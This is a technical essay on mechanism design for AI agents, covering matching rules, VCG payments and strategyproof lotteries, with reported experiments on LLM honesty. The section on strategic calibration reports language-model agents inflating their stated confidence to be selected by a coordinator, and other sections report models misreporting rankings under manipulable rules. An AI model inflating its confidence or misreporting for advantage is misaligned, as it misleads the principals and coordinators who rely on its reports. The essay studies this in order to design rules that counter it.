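A proof of strategyproofness establishes which report serves an agent best, but not whether a language model will submit it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether models do. In each trial, five agents submitted rankings of five partners, each of which could accept one agent. All five agents ran on the same model, either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and could see everyone's true preferences and priorities. The experiment used five sets of preferences and three settings (a job market, high-school admissions and nursery places), with 100 trials for each combination of model, matching rule, preferences and setting.

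Hoshino and colleagues tested the four rules above, using a random order for serial dictatorship, as well as *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*. This variant looks for an applicant who temporarily holds a place, causing someone else to be rejected, but later loses it. In the supplier example, Speed is such an applicant at A. The variant deletes A from Speed's list and starts again, which gives Cost A and Security B and leaves Speed with C. This makes the agents better off overall, but an agent can sometimes gain by lying.

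| Rule | Strategyproof for applicants? | Honest reports by models | Honest reports by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted variant | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston rule | No | Rare | Lies common |

The figures for people come from earlier experiments. The closest comparison between people and models is for deferred acceptance and its variant. There, Hoshino and colleagues reused an earlier experiment's instructions and averaged the models' results over the two sets of preferences that match that experiment's. People were more honest under the variant, even though only the standard rule is strategyproof. The models were more honest under the standard rule, as the theory predicts.

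The models generally benefited from lying under the Boston rule, which suggests that they understood how to exploit it. Under the efficiency-adjusted variant, their lies often left them worse off, even when their preferences made a beneficial lie possible.

Top trading cycles is the clearest exception to the theory because it is strategyproof, yet both models were almost always less honest under it than under deferred acceptance. Gemini was usually less honest under it than under the efficiency-adjusted variant of deferred acceptance, which isn't strategyproof. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood the complicated procedure or reasoned too elaborately about strategy, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

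Some of these misreports may have been harmless, because the experiment counts a report as honest only if it matches the true ranking exactly. An agent that sees it has no chance of getting its first choice may leave that choice out or rank it lower without getting a worse assignment. But the misreport can still affect other agents, and in some job-market settings top trading cycles produced an efficient assignment in fewer than half of the trials.

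Honesty remains an agent's best choice even when the others make mistakes, but stability and efficiency are guaranteed only if the agents are actually honest. Even so, deferred acceptance gave a stable assignment in at least 86% of trials in every setting, compared with at most 60% when the agents negotiated freely in randomly chosen pairs.

### How much the wording matters

Hoshino and colleagues used one description of each rule. Zhu and colleagues varied the description of deferred acceptance for four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a market with four students and four schools. They measured the share of school pairs that a model put in the wrong order.

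| Instructions | Average error |
|---|---|
| Standard description | 4.2% |
| Possible acceptances and rejections set out as a tree | 1.7% |
| Short note that a rejection only redirects the application | 0.2% |
| Instruction to be averse to risk | About 19% |

An error of 4.2% is equivalent to swapping two neighbouring schools in one of every four rankings. The rule was the same throughout, so the proof covers all four rows. Asking the models to plan through the rounds or think about other students' beliefs made them less accurate overall.

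Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the ranking with a series of simpler questions, such as whether a particular school is the student's favourite among those left. For some priority orders, this can make deferred acceptance *obviously strategyproof*, meaning that at any point where an agent might first depart from honesty, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. Claude 3.5 Haiku still answered 8.2% of these questions wrongly, while the other three models had error rates of 0% to 1.4%.

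The wording effects make it hard to tell whether the models in Hoshino and colleagues' experiment had trouble with top trading cycles itself or with its description. Repeating a prompt 100 times shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not how they would change with different wording. The setting mattered too, since GPT-5.2 was less honest as a job seeker than as a student or parent. The published example prompt for deferred acceptance also includes the extra stage of the efficiency-adjusted variant. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, since identical prompts would be unlikely to produce such different rates of honesty.

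Two models from 2025, one with its extended reasoning turned off, are also a poor guide to how other models behave. Both sometimes named the rule or its dominant strategy without being given it in the prompt, so they may have been recalling published advice. A company that invents its own allocation rule can't count on such recall, even if it has proved the rule strategyproof. It would need to test the rule with the models and instructions it plans to use, and check whether any misreports change the allocation.

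## Charging agents for their influence

The rules for dividing goods work because each agent cares only about its own share. That doesn't help when Cost, Security and Speed must share one supplier. But the company can restrict their preferences in another way, by charging each agent for the effect of its report on the others. Cost would still prefer A to B, but it would have to consider whether A is worth the extra charge.

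### Preferences that include a payment

A result now consists of a supplier and an amount for each agent to pay. An agent has *quasi-linear* preferences if it judges a result by the value it places on the supplier minus its own payment. Cost values A at 10 and B at 6, so it prefers A at a price of 3 to B for free, but prefers B for free to A at a price of 5.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because some rankings of these results are impossible. No agent would rather pay more for the same supplier. Rankings are also restricted across suppliers, since Cost will pay exactly 4 more for A than for B, whether B is free or costs 2. An agent's three values therefore determine its ranking of every combination of supplier and payment.

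The values in the supplier example now have to be amounts of money, or of something else that agents can pay with. This makes them comparable, and they add up to 15 for A, 18 for B and 9 for C. The agents would together pay most for B, but B may not do them the most good, because a rich agent can offer more for something it needs less.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule in papers from 1961, 1971 and 1973.

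1. Each agent reports a value for every option.
2. The option with the highest total wins.
3. Each agent pays the highest total the others could have had without it, minus the total they get from the winner.

The payment is what the agent's participation costs the others. In the supplier example, B wins and only Speed pays.

| Agent | Others' totals for A, B, C | Others' best total | Others' total for B | Payment |
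|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5, 12, 9 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Security | 10, 10, 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Speed | 15, 14, 0 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

Without Speed, A would win, and Cost and Security would be better off by 1 in total. Speed therefore pays 1, and since B is worth 4 to it, it is left with 3.

If Speed reports a value of 20 for C, C wins. Cost and Security together get nothing from C and would have got 15 from A, so Speed pays 15 for a supplier worth 9 to it. If Cost instead reports 14 for A, A wins. Security and Speed together get 5 from A and would have got 12 from B, so Cost pays 7. A is worth 10 to Cost, so it nets 3, compared with the 6 it would have netted by reporting honestly.

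In effect, each agent faces a list of prices that its own report can't change. The next table shows the agents' true values minus these prices.

| Agent | Net value of A | Net value of B | Net value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 − 7 = 3 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Security | 5 − 0 = 5 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Speed | 0 − 0 = 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 9 − 15 = −6 |

At these prices, all three agents want B. This is no coincidence, and the proof that VCG is strategyproof explains why. Let v(x) be an agent's true value for option x, S(x) the total that the others report for x, and M the largest value of S. If x wins, the agent pays M − S(x), so its net value is

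v(x) − (M − S(x)) = (v(x) + S(x)) − M.

The agent's report doesn't affect M, so the agent wants the option with the highest v(x) + S(x). The rule picks the option with the highest sum of the agent's reported value and S(x). If the agent reports v honestly, the rule picks the option the agent wants, so no lie can get it anything better. The proof doesn't assume that the others are honest, so honesty is a dominant strategy. It does assume that each agent reports only once, and an agent that can enter under several false names can sometimes avoid the charges.

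### Which rules payments can make truthful

A company might want to give some agents more influence than others or favor some suppliers. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, describe a weighted form of VCG that multiplies each agent's values by a fixed weight and adds a fixed bonus to each option. If the company gives A a bonus of 4 because it already has a contract with A, then A beats B by 19 to 18. Cost then pays 3, and honesty is still a dominant strategy.

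The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that payments can make a rule strategyproof only if it always picks the option with the highest weighted total of agents' values plus a fixed bonus for that option. This holds when there are at least three options, all of which can win, and agents may have any values. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) calls these rules *affine maximizers*. When only one agent has a positive weight, that agent is a dictator who chooses from a fixed price list.

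So payments can't stop agents from manipulating Borda, for example. Suppose the other two agents report their true rankings. The price of each supplier can't depend on what Cost reports, because Cost would always use the report that got it the same supplier for less. The extra price of A over B is therefore a fixed amount, p.

- With its true values of 10, 6 and 0, Cost gets B under Borda. It could get A by reporting A, C, B, so p must be at least 4 to deter it.
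- If Cost's true values were 10 for A, 9 for B and 9.5 for C, its honest ranking would be A, C, B and it would get A. It could get B by reporting A, B, C, so p must be at most 1.

No price meets both conditions. Roberts's theorem also excludes the rule that picks the supplier whose value to the worst-off agent is highest. A company that uses payments to get truthful reports has to accept a rule that maximises a weighted total, even if it would rather protect the worst-off agent.

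### The money left over

If the company divides Speed's payment of 1 equally among the three agents, the other two have a reason to make Speed pay more. Security could report a value of 7 for A instead of 5. B would still win, by 18 to 17, but Speed would pay 3, and Security's share would rise from one third to 1.

Changing the payment formula won't solve this problem. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that efficient rules with dominant strategies all belong to the class Groves proposed. Under these rules, each agent pays an amount that depends only on the others' reports, minus the total value the others reported for the winning option. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that this still holds under many restrictions on the agents' values, such as requiring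 every value to lie between 0 and 10.

A small example shows why payments of this form can't always cancel out. Suppose Cost and Security are deciding whether to buy a monitoring system, and each may value it at anything from −3 to 3. Under an efficient rule, they buy it if the two values add up to more than zero. The example uses four of the possible cases.

| Cost's value | Security's value | Total value of the efficient decision |
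|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 |
| −3 | 3 | 0 |

Let g(s) be the part of Cost's payment that depends on Security's value s, and h(c) the part of Security's payment that depends on Cost's value c. The payments add up to zero only if g(s) + h(c) equals the total in the last column. Adding the first two rows gives g(3) + h(3) + g(−3) + h(−3) = 6. Adding the last two rows gives the same four terms, but with a sum of 0. Both can't be true, so in at least one row, money is left over or somebody has to add some.

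The leftover money matters little if the company owns all three agents, since it only moves between the company's own accounts. If the agents belong to different firms, the firms lose the money, and whoever receives it must have no say in the decision. The amounts may be small in large groups. Hellwig (2021) found that the surplus in public goods provision tends to zero as the number of participants grows.

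The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a rule that is both efficient and budget-balanced, but it guarantees that honesty is an agent's best choice only if the agent expects the others to be honest and holds the right beliefs about how likely their possible values are. Hellwig shows that budget balance and efficiency conflict again if incentives must hold under different beliefs.

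### Trade between two parties

The balanced rule has another drawback, which is that some agents may expect to lose by taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem is unavoidable when one party sells something to another. (The second author is the Satterthwaite of the voting theorem.)

Suppose Security holds a block of computing time that Speed wants to buy. Each knows only its own value for the block, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They should trade whenever Speed values the block more than Security does. Under VCG, Speed pays Security's reported value, and Security receives Speed's reported value. If Security reports 0.3 and Speed reports 0.8, Speed pays 0.3, Security receives 0.8, and an outsider must supply the remaining 0.5.

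Myerson and Satterthwaite required only that honesty be an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. Even so, they proved that no procedure can do all of the following:

- trade exactly when the buyer values the item more;
- leave neither party expecting to lose by taking part;
- operate without outside money.

The revelation argument extends this result to every form of bargaining, however many offers the parties exchange. The result assumes that the two parties' values are independent, that their ranges overlap, and that any value within each range is possible. If the seller's value could only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 would work perfectly.

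In the example with values from 0 to 1, an efficient procedure requires the outsider to pay an average subsidy of at least 1/6, which is also the average gain from efficient trade. Without a subsidy, the best procedure allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This prevents 44% of worthwhile trades but loses only 16% of the total gain, because the prevented trades are the least valuable.

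Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that a simple bargaining game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, neither names its true value. A seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4, so one that values the block at 0.3 asks for 0.45. A protocol that rewards misreporting can therefore do as well as any honest one.

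*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) applies the theorem to AI agents that bargain for landlords and tenants over energy-saving renovations, where the landlord pays for the work and the tenant gets the lower bills. Ghoroghi suggests giving up budget balance, with a public subsidy as the price. Ghoroghi's research agenda includes the open question of how large the subsidy would need to be.

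### What a payment means to an AI agent

VCG works only if an agent treats a payment as a loss on the same scale as the value it gets from the result. Whether an AI agent does so depends on what it pays with.

An agent may spend money belonging to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The relevant values are then the principal's, so the agent has to know how much the principal would pay for a better supplier. An agent may instead pay in compute credits, which are worth only what it can later do with them. An agent that expects its credits to expire tomorrow loses nothing by spending them today. During training, a developer can subtract payments from the reward signal. This builds quasi-linear preferences into the reward, but the trained model may not pursue exactly that reward, and a deployed model may not treat a number in its prompt as a loss.

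Ma and colleagues worked out which departures from quasi-linear preferences VCG can tolerate. A credit can be worth more to one agent than to another, but the extra amount an agent would pay for A over B must stay the same however much it is already paying for B. They call preferences that meet this condition *parallel*.

A tight budget violates this condition. Suppose Speed has only 10 credits, and values C at 20 and B at 12. If B is free, Speed would pay 8 more for C, but if B costs 10, Speed has no credits left to pay the extra 8. Ma and colleagues list budget limits and points-based allocation schemes among the cases where preferences may not be quasi-linear.

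They also prove that a small departure from quasi-linear preferences can leave only dictatorships. Suppose there are at least three options, agents may have any quasi-linear preferences, and all but one of the agents might also have some preference that isn't parallel. If a rule is strategyproof, doesn't use chance, lets every option win, never pays the agents and never leaves an honest agent worse off than getting its last choice for free, then it must be a dictatorship with a fixed price list. The last two conditions are unnecessary if an agent's cost of paying a credit can take either of two rates, depending on which option wins, however close the rates are.

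Like the original theorem, this one concerns perfect strategyproofness. If the two rates are almost equal, an agent can gain only slightly by lying under VCG, and a designer may not mind. Tight budgets are a more serious problem. A designer who uses credits should make unspent credits useful later and give agents enough that they rarely run out.

### A test with a single item

When agents bid for one item, VCG becomes a *second-price auction*. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is the value the others lose because the winner took part. Albayaydh and Zhao used this rule in the auction mentioned earlier, where one model always bid its exact value and the other almost never did. Three bidders received values of 40, 65 and 90 in their prompts. With both models, the bidder with the value of 90 won every time.

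The less exact model, Llama 3.1 8B, made winning bids between 75 and 100. If the runner-up bids 65, all of these bids win at the same price, so the errors cost the bidder nothing. But against a rival that bids 85, a bid of 75 would lose an item the bidder could have bought for 5 less than its value. The test shows that this model bids imprecisely, but the values were too far apart to show whether it would bid carefully when precision matters. Albayaydh and Zhao note that checking only who won would have shown no difference between the two models.

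### When confidence decides whose work is used

A coordinator of several language-model agents often can't use all of their work, so it may ask each agent how confident it is and use the work of the most confident. This gives agents a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do.

In each of 200 web searches, six agents proposed documents, and the coordinator used those from the two agents with the highest confidence. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two smaller Qwen3 models. The researchers fixed each agent's documents and initial confidence, then told the same model different payoffs and asked for a final confidence under each. The last column counts only agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection.

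| Payoff stated to the agent | Average change in confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| A benefit for being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit and a score for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The accuracy score was a *proper scoring rule*, which means an agent maximises its expected score by reporting what it believes. Zhou and colleagues used the Brier score, which deducts the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome (1 if the work is relevant, 0 if it isn't). If an agent overstates its confidence by d, its expected score falls by d². An agent that reports 0.7 when it believes 0.6 therefore loses only 0.01.

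Selection is all or nothing, so an agent just below the cutoff can gain the full benefit with a tiny exaggeration. If selection is worth 0.25, any exaggeration of less than 0.5 that gets the agent selected is profitable. A heavier penalty shrinks this range but never removes it.

Zhou and colleagues compared two payment rules that do remove it. *Compensated proper scoring*, which the computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed in 2011, deducts exactly what the agent gains from being selected, leaving only the accuracy score. Zhou and colleagues' own rule, *audited pivot scoring*, also credits a selected agent with the outcome of its work and charges it a VCG payment for the agent it displaces.

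For example, suppose the coordinator has two places of equal value, and three agents believe their work is relevant with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If the third agent exaggerates and takes the second agent's place, it gets a credit of 0.6 on average and pays 0.7, so it loses 0.1 plus the penalty for inaccuracy. By the VCG argument, no report does better than an honest one, and the accuracy score makes every other report strictly worse.

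The researchers then gave the agents a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every possible report without marking the best one.

| Payment rule | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Same selection and order as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit and accuracy score | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated proper scoring | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Under the uncompensated rule, more agents crossed the cutoff with the calculator than without it (75.3% against 51.6%). The two experiments used different instructions, but we would expect this increase if the calculator helped agents find profitable lies. Zhou and colleagues report no test of the compensated rules without the calculator. Their results therefore show that models can usually choose well from a table of payoffs, but not whether models would recognise on their own that honesty is best. The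 payoffs were also just figures that the researchers gave the models.

Exaggeration can make the outcome much worse. In a second task, six specialist agents diagnosed database faults and competed for two places. A program chose each agent's report to maximize that agent's payoff, so the experiment tested the rules and not the models. The selected pair met the task's standard for success in 62.7% of cases under the accuracy score with an uncompensated benefit, and in 90.7% under audited pivot scoring.

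Both compensated rules require the coordinator to know how much each agent benefits from being selected. For example, if selection also brings an agent's owner new customers and the coordinator doesn't deduct this benefit, agents near the cutoff can again gain by exaggerating. When the researchers misstated the benefit by 5% in a simulation, the selection matched the one honest reports would have produced in only 46.5% of cases under audited pivot scoring and about 15% under compensated proper scoring. Zhou and colleagues also leave open who would fund the payments.

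The coordinator can check a random share of outcomes instead of all of them and scale up the payments to match, which leaves the average payment unchanged. But when it checked only a tenth of outcomes, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high in the search task and 30 times as high in the database task. This would matter to an agent that dislikes risk or has few credits.

### Preferences that change with the prompt

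A language model may prefer A under one prompt and B under another. Guo (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that VCG fails for such agents. According to Guo's theorem, there is always some set of prompts under which an agent gains by reporting the values it would have had under a different prompt.

The proof's payment formula has a sign error. It reverses the two terms of the VCG charge, so an agent receives money for harming the others. In the supplier example, Cost would receive 7 for making A win instead of paying 7, and would end up with 17. With the correct charge, the lie in the proof could benefit the agent only if it led to an option with a higher total value than the honest winner. No such option exists, because the honest winner has the highest total.

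The argument also does not depend on changing preferences. Guo compares the honest report and the lie using the agent's values under its actual prompt, and those values stay fixed. If the proof were right, VCG would also fail for people whose preferences never change.

Prompts can still cause a different kind of trouble. The proof that VCG is strategyproof uses the same values v to define an agent's honest report and to calculate its gain. A language model meets this condition if its prompt is set before it reports and doesn't change. Different prompts give it different preferences, and VCG is strategyproof for all of them.

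Suppose instead that Cost's owner values A at 10, but a prompt that stresses low prices leads the model to report 14. A wins, and the owner pays 7 and nets 3, when it could have had 6. The figures are the same as when Cost exaggerated on purpose, but this is not manipulation, because the model reported the values its prompt gave it. The proof does not apply here because it assumes that the reported values are those of the party that pays.

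An owner might also choose the prompt to influence the result. The owner is then the real agent, and it chooses a report by choosing the prompt. VCG gives the owner no reason to choose a prompt that produces an exaggerated report, for the same reason that Cost had no reason to exaggerate.

Guo recommends obviously strategyproof protocols, which make it easier to see at each step that honesty is best. These may well help models that reason poorly about strategy, but they don't settle which prompt's values should count. Guo's bound on the chance that a preference reverses partway through also grows with the number of decision points. This favours protocols like VCG that ask for a single report. A company that uses VCG can address the problem more directly by fixing each agent's prompt in advance and checking that rewording it doesn't change the values the agent reports.

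## Letting chance decide

If the agents have nothing suitable to pay with, the company can drop a different condition of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and let the rule use chance. The rule then returns a *lottery*, which gives each supplier a probability of winning, and a random draw picks the winner.

### How agents compare lotteries

An agent's ranking of A, B and C doesn't determine which lotteries over them it prefers. Suppose the company uses plurality and breaks ties with an equal lottery. If everyone votes honestly in the supplier example, each supplier wins with probability 1/3, and Speed's expected value is (0 + 4 + 9)/3 = 4.33. If Speed votes for B instead, B wins and Speed gets 4, so it has no reason to lie. But if B were worth 5 to Speed, its ranking would be the same, the lottery would be worth 4.67, and Speed would gain by voting for B.

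In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) assumes that agents compare lotteries by *expected utility*, the average of the options' values weighted by their probabilities. A rule is strategyproof if no misreport can raise an agent's expected utility, whatever values fit its ranking. Plurality with random tie-breaks fails this test because the Speed that values B at 5 can raise its expected utility by misreporting.

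An equivalent test uses only the agents' rankings. If an agent's true ranking is C, B, A, then no lie may raise the probability that C wins, or the probability that either C or B wins. Speed's vote for B raises the second probability from 2/3 to 1.

### Some strategyproof lotteries

Under *random ballot*, the company draws one agent's report and buys from that agent's first choice. A report matters only if the company draws it, and in that case the agent does best by ranking its true favourite first. Gibbard also describes a rule that draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. An agent that misreports its order of those two can only help the one it likes less.

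A protocol can also choose each supplier with probability proportional to its Borda points. Lederer (2023) calls this the randomized Borda rule in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*. Under ordinary Borda, Cost could make A win by moving one point from B to C. Under the randomized rule, the same lie moves a probability of 1/9 from B to C, and Cost loses 6/9 on average.

| Rule | A | B | C | Expected total value |
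|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 14 |
| Probabilities proportional to Borda points | 3/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 15 |
| Random pair, then majority vote | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 17 |
| B for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |

### Gibbard's theorem for lotteries

A *mixture* picks one of several rules with fixed probabilities and applies it. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery rule has the same basic structure:

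A strategyproof rule that returns a lottery for every profile of strict rankings is a mixture of rules, each of which either depends on only one agent's report or can select only two fixed options.

Conversely, any mixture of strategyproof rules is strategyproof. Random ballot mixes three dictatorships, and the random-pair rule mixes three majority votes. The Borda lottery is also such a mixture, because it is equivalent to drawing one agent's report and choosing its first choice with probability 2/3 and its second with probability 1/3.

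The proof depends on what happens when an agent swaps two neighbouring options in the ranking it reports. Suppose Cost swaps B and C, which it ranks below A, and A's probability rises. If Cost cares almost only about A, it gains by lying. If A's probability falls instead, an agent whose true ranking is A, C, B can gain in the same way by swapping B and C back. So if no agent can gain by lying, a swap can only move probability between the two swapped options.

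Suppose Cost swaps A and B, which moves some probability from A to B. The amount can't depend on how Security orders B and C, because Security's reordering them doesn't change A's probability, whether it happens before or after Cost's swap. The amount can therefore depend only on Cost's own ranking and on how the agents order A and B, and Gibbard shows that it is the sum of one part for each. The parts that depend on a single agent's ranking make up the one-agent rules in the mixture, and the rest make up the two-option rules.

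This result gives another proof of the original theorem. A rule that doesn't use chance can't be a mixture of rules that ever disagree, so it must be a single rule of one of these types. If it depends on only one agent and is strategyproof, that agent always gets its favourite among the possible outcomes.

### Why efficiency leaves only random dictatorship

The random-pair rule had the highest expected total of the three lotteries, but it can choose a supplier even when every agent prefers another. If all three agents rank A first, B second and C third, B still wins whenever the company draws B and C, which happens a third of the time. The Borda lottery also gives B a probability of 1/3 for these rankings.

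Suppose the company requires that an option have no chance of winning if there is another option that everybody prefers. With at least three options, this leaves only mixtures of dictatorships, a result Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein.

- The mixture can't include a rule that selects only A or B, because all the agents might rank C first.
- If the mixture includes a rule that depends only on Cost's report, that rule must always pick Cost's favourite. Suppose it sometimes picked B when Cost ranked A first. The other agents might also prefer A to B, and since the rule ignores their reports, B would still have a chance.

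The only rules left are *random dictatorships*, which give each agent a fixed probability of making the decision. Lederer shows that any rule close to meeting the efficiency condition must also be close to a random dictatorship, so relaxing that condition slightly gains little. Asking agents for values instead of rankings doesn't help much either, because a version of the theorem by Aanund Hylland, which Lederer cites, covers such reports.

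Restricting the agents' preferences does help. Lederer shows that if some option always beats every other in a majority vote, as B does in the supplier example, a rule can mix random dictatorship with choosing that option and remain strategyproof.

### Equal chances and a poor compromise

Once the company has drawn an agent, that agent decides alone and the other reports count for nothing. Before the draw, however, nobody is a dictator. If all the probabilities are equal, the rule is anonymous, and Cost, Security and Speed each have the same chance of deciding. A group that shares a favourite can also secure it a probability equal to the group's share of the agents. Under plurality, by contrast, 51% of the agents can always get their way and the other 49% may never do so. (Counting agents equally has its own weakness, since an agent that can copy itself gets extra lottery tickets.)

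Random serial dictatorship also treats agents alike, by randomly drawing the order in which they choose their private shares. When the agents must share one supplier, the lottery loses more value. Its expected total value is 14, compared with 18 for B, and a third of the time the company buys from C, which two of the three agents rank last.

Random dictatorship ignores second choices, so it can miss a compromise that everybody likes. Suppose one agent values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. Random dictatorship chooses A or C with probability 1/2 each, so each agent's expected value is 5, although B would give both of them 9.

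Gibbard uses an example of this kind to prove that a stronger efficiency condition leaves only ordinary dictatorship. This condition rules out any outcome where every agent would prefer another lottery. If two agents each have some chance of deciding, all the agents might, depending on their values, prefer a compromise to the draw. A rule that always lets the same agent decide avoids this problem, because no other lottery can make that agent better off.

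### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply a similar lottery to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The person should do what this parliament would decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Ord.

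Newberry and Ord tentatively favour *proportional chances voting*, in which each delegate casts one vote and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They chose this rule partly because, under plurality, one theory's delegates would decide everything if they made up 51% of the parliament. They also wanted to encourage compromise. Each vote for an option makes it more likely to win, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority that would otherwise vote for something the majority dislikes. A theory's number of delegates doesn't depend on how much is at stake according to that theory, so extreme claims about the stakes can't give it control of the parliament.

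In their main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry.

| Moral view | Delegates | Permissible meals |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30 | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

If the delegates vote for meals that their own theory permits, Kira has a 40% chance of eating pork pie. But they may bargain first, by trading votes on one issue for votes on another, proposing new options or agreeing to support a compromise. Most of them strongly oppose pork pie, some strongly oppose clams and nobody strongly opposes curry, so Newberry and Ord think curry is the most plausible outcome.

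One objection is that this rule is random dictatorship, since it gives each option the same chance of winning as drawing one vote at random. Newberry and Ord acknowledge the similarity but think the name is misleading, because it suggests that one voter gets its way entirely, while the vote drawn may be for a compromise. This is a fair point about the outcome, but agents can also bargain before an ordinary random ballot. The voting rule is the same in both cases, and whether bargaining improves the result depends on whether the agents keep their promises.

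Suppose the two agents from the earlier example are moral theories with 50 delegates each, and they agree to vote for B. The table gives the expected value for the first theory, then the second.

| | Second votes for B | Second votes for C |
|---|---|---|
| First votes for B | 9, 9 | 4.5, 9.5 |
| First votes for A | 9.5, 4.5 | 5, 5 |

Because the voting rule is strategyproof, each theory does better by voting for its favourite, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) makes the same criticism of random ballot, which gives voters no incentive to vote for a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice.

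If deals are binding, the theories can reach B, but they have a reason to lie while bargaining. The first theory could pretend that it hardly likes B and demand that 40 of its delegates still vote for A while everyone else votes for B. This deal is worth 9.4 to the first theory and 5.4 to the second, which would accept it because it gets only 5 without a deal. So bargaining can improve on random dictatorship, but the whole protocol is no longer strategyproof.

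Newberry and Ord also worry that the draw might select an option with very little support. They suggest that the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery would decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins. They admit that real delegates would eventually notice, but their delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they don't. They add that the same approach could deal with incentives to misreport. A company with real agents can't stipulate what those agents will believe.

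### A lottery as the fallback

In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) propose a way to reach a compromise without binding deals. Each agent submits a consensus ballot and a fallback ballot, naming one option on each. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the option on a randomly drawn fallback ballot wins.

In the two-agent example, each agent gets 9 if both name B as the consensus. If either backs out, the fallback lottery gives each 5. Now, breaking the agreement cancels it for both agents, so neither can exploit the other's cooperation.

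The choice of fallback can affect whether a majority accepts a compromise. Heitzig and Simmons imagine a group of ten in which six people favour A, four favour B, and all like C almost as much as their favourite. If the fallback is a majority vote, the six can block C and get A. If it is random ballot, blocking C gives them a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, so they have a reason to accept C.

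This wouldn't be quite enough in the supplier example. Cost and Security prefer B to an equal lottery, but Speed values the lottery at 4.33 and B at 4, so Speed would block B. If Security paid Speed 1, Speed would get 5 and accept B, and Security would still get 7, more than its 4.33 from the lottery.

The method is only partly strategyproof. Naming one's true favourite on the fallback ballot is always best, because that ballot matters only if the draw picks it. But the best consensus ballot depends on the other agents' ballots. If two compromises would satisfy everybody, an agent does best to name whichever one the others will name. Agents may also get stuck without a consensus. If Cost names A, Security names B and Speed names C, none of them can create one by changing only its own ballot.

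*Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2014) shows that designers can improve on random dictatorship for everyone, but only by giving up some strategyproofness, because an agent's behaviour under the better rules may depend on what it believes about the others.

Heitzig and Simmons also describe a version in which agents rate the options. The company draws a consensus ballot, and the option on it wins if every agent rates it at least as highly as the fallback lottery. Honest ratings are optimal, but agents may now have a reason to lie on the fallback ballot. Suppose Cost values B at 7 instead of 6, and all three consensus ballots name B. With honest fallback ballots, Speed's ratings still block B. If Security falsely names A as its favourite, the fallback becomes A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. That lottery is worth 3 to Speed and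 6.67 to Cost, so both now rate B above it. B wins, and Security gets 8 instead of 4.33.

### Partial consensus and conditional approval

Requiring everybody to agree becomes impractical in large groups. One alternative is to ask agents which options they approve, draw one agent at random, and choose the most widely approved option on that agent's list. But this rewards agents for leaving others to compromise.

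Suppose three agents each value their own favourite at 10, the others' favourites at 0 and a compromise at 9. If all of them approve the compromise, it wins and each gets 9. If one agent instead approves only its favourite, the compromise wins with probability 2/3 and the agent's favourite wins with probability 1/3, so the agent's expected value rises to 9.33.

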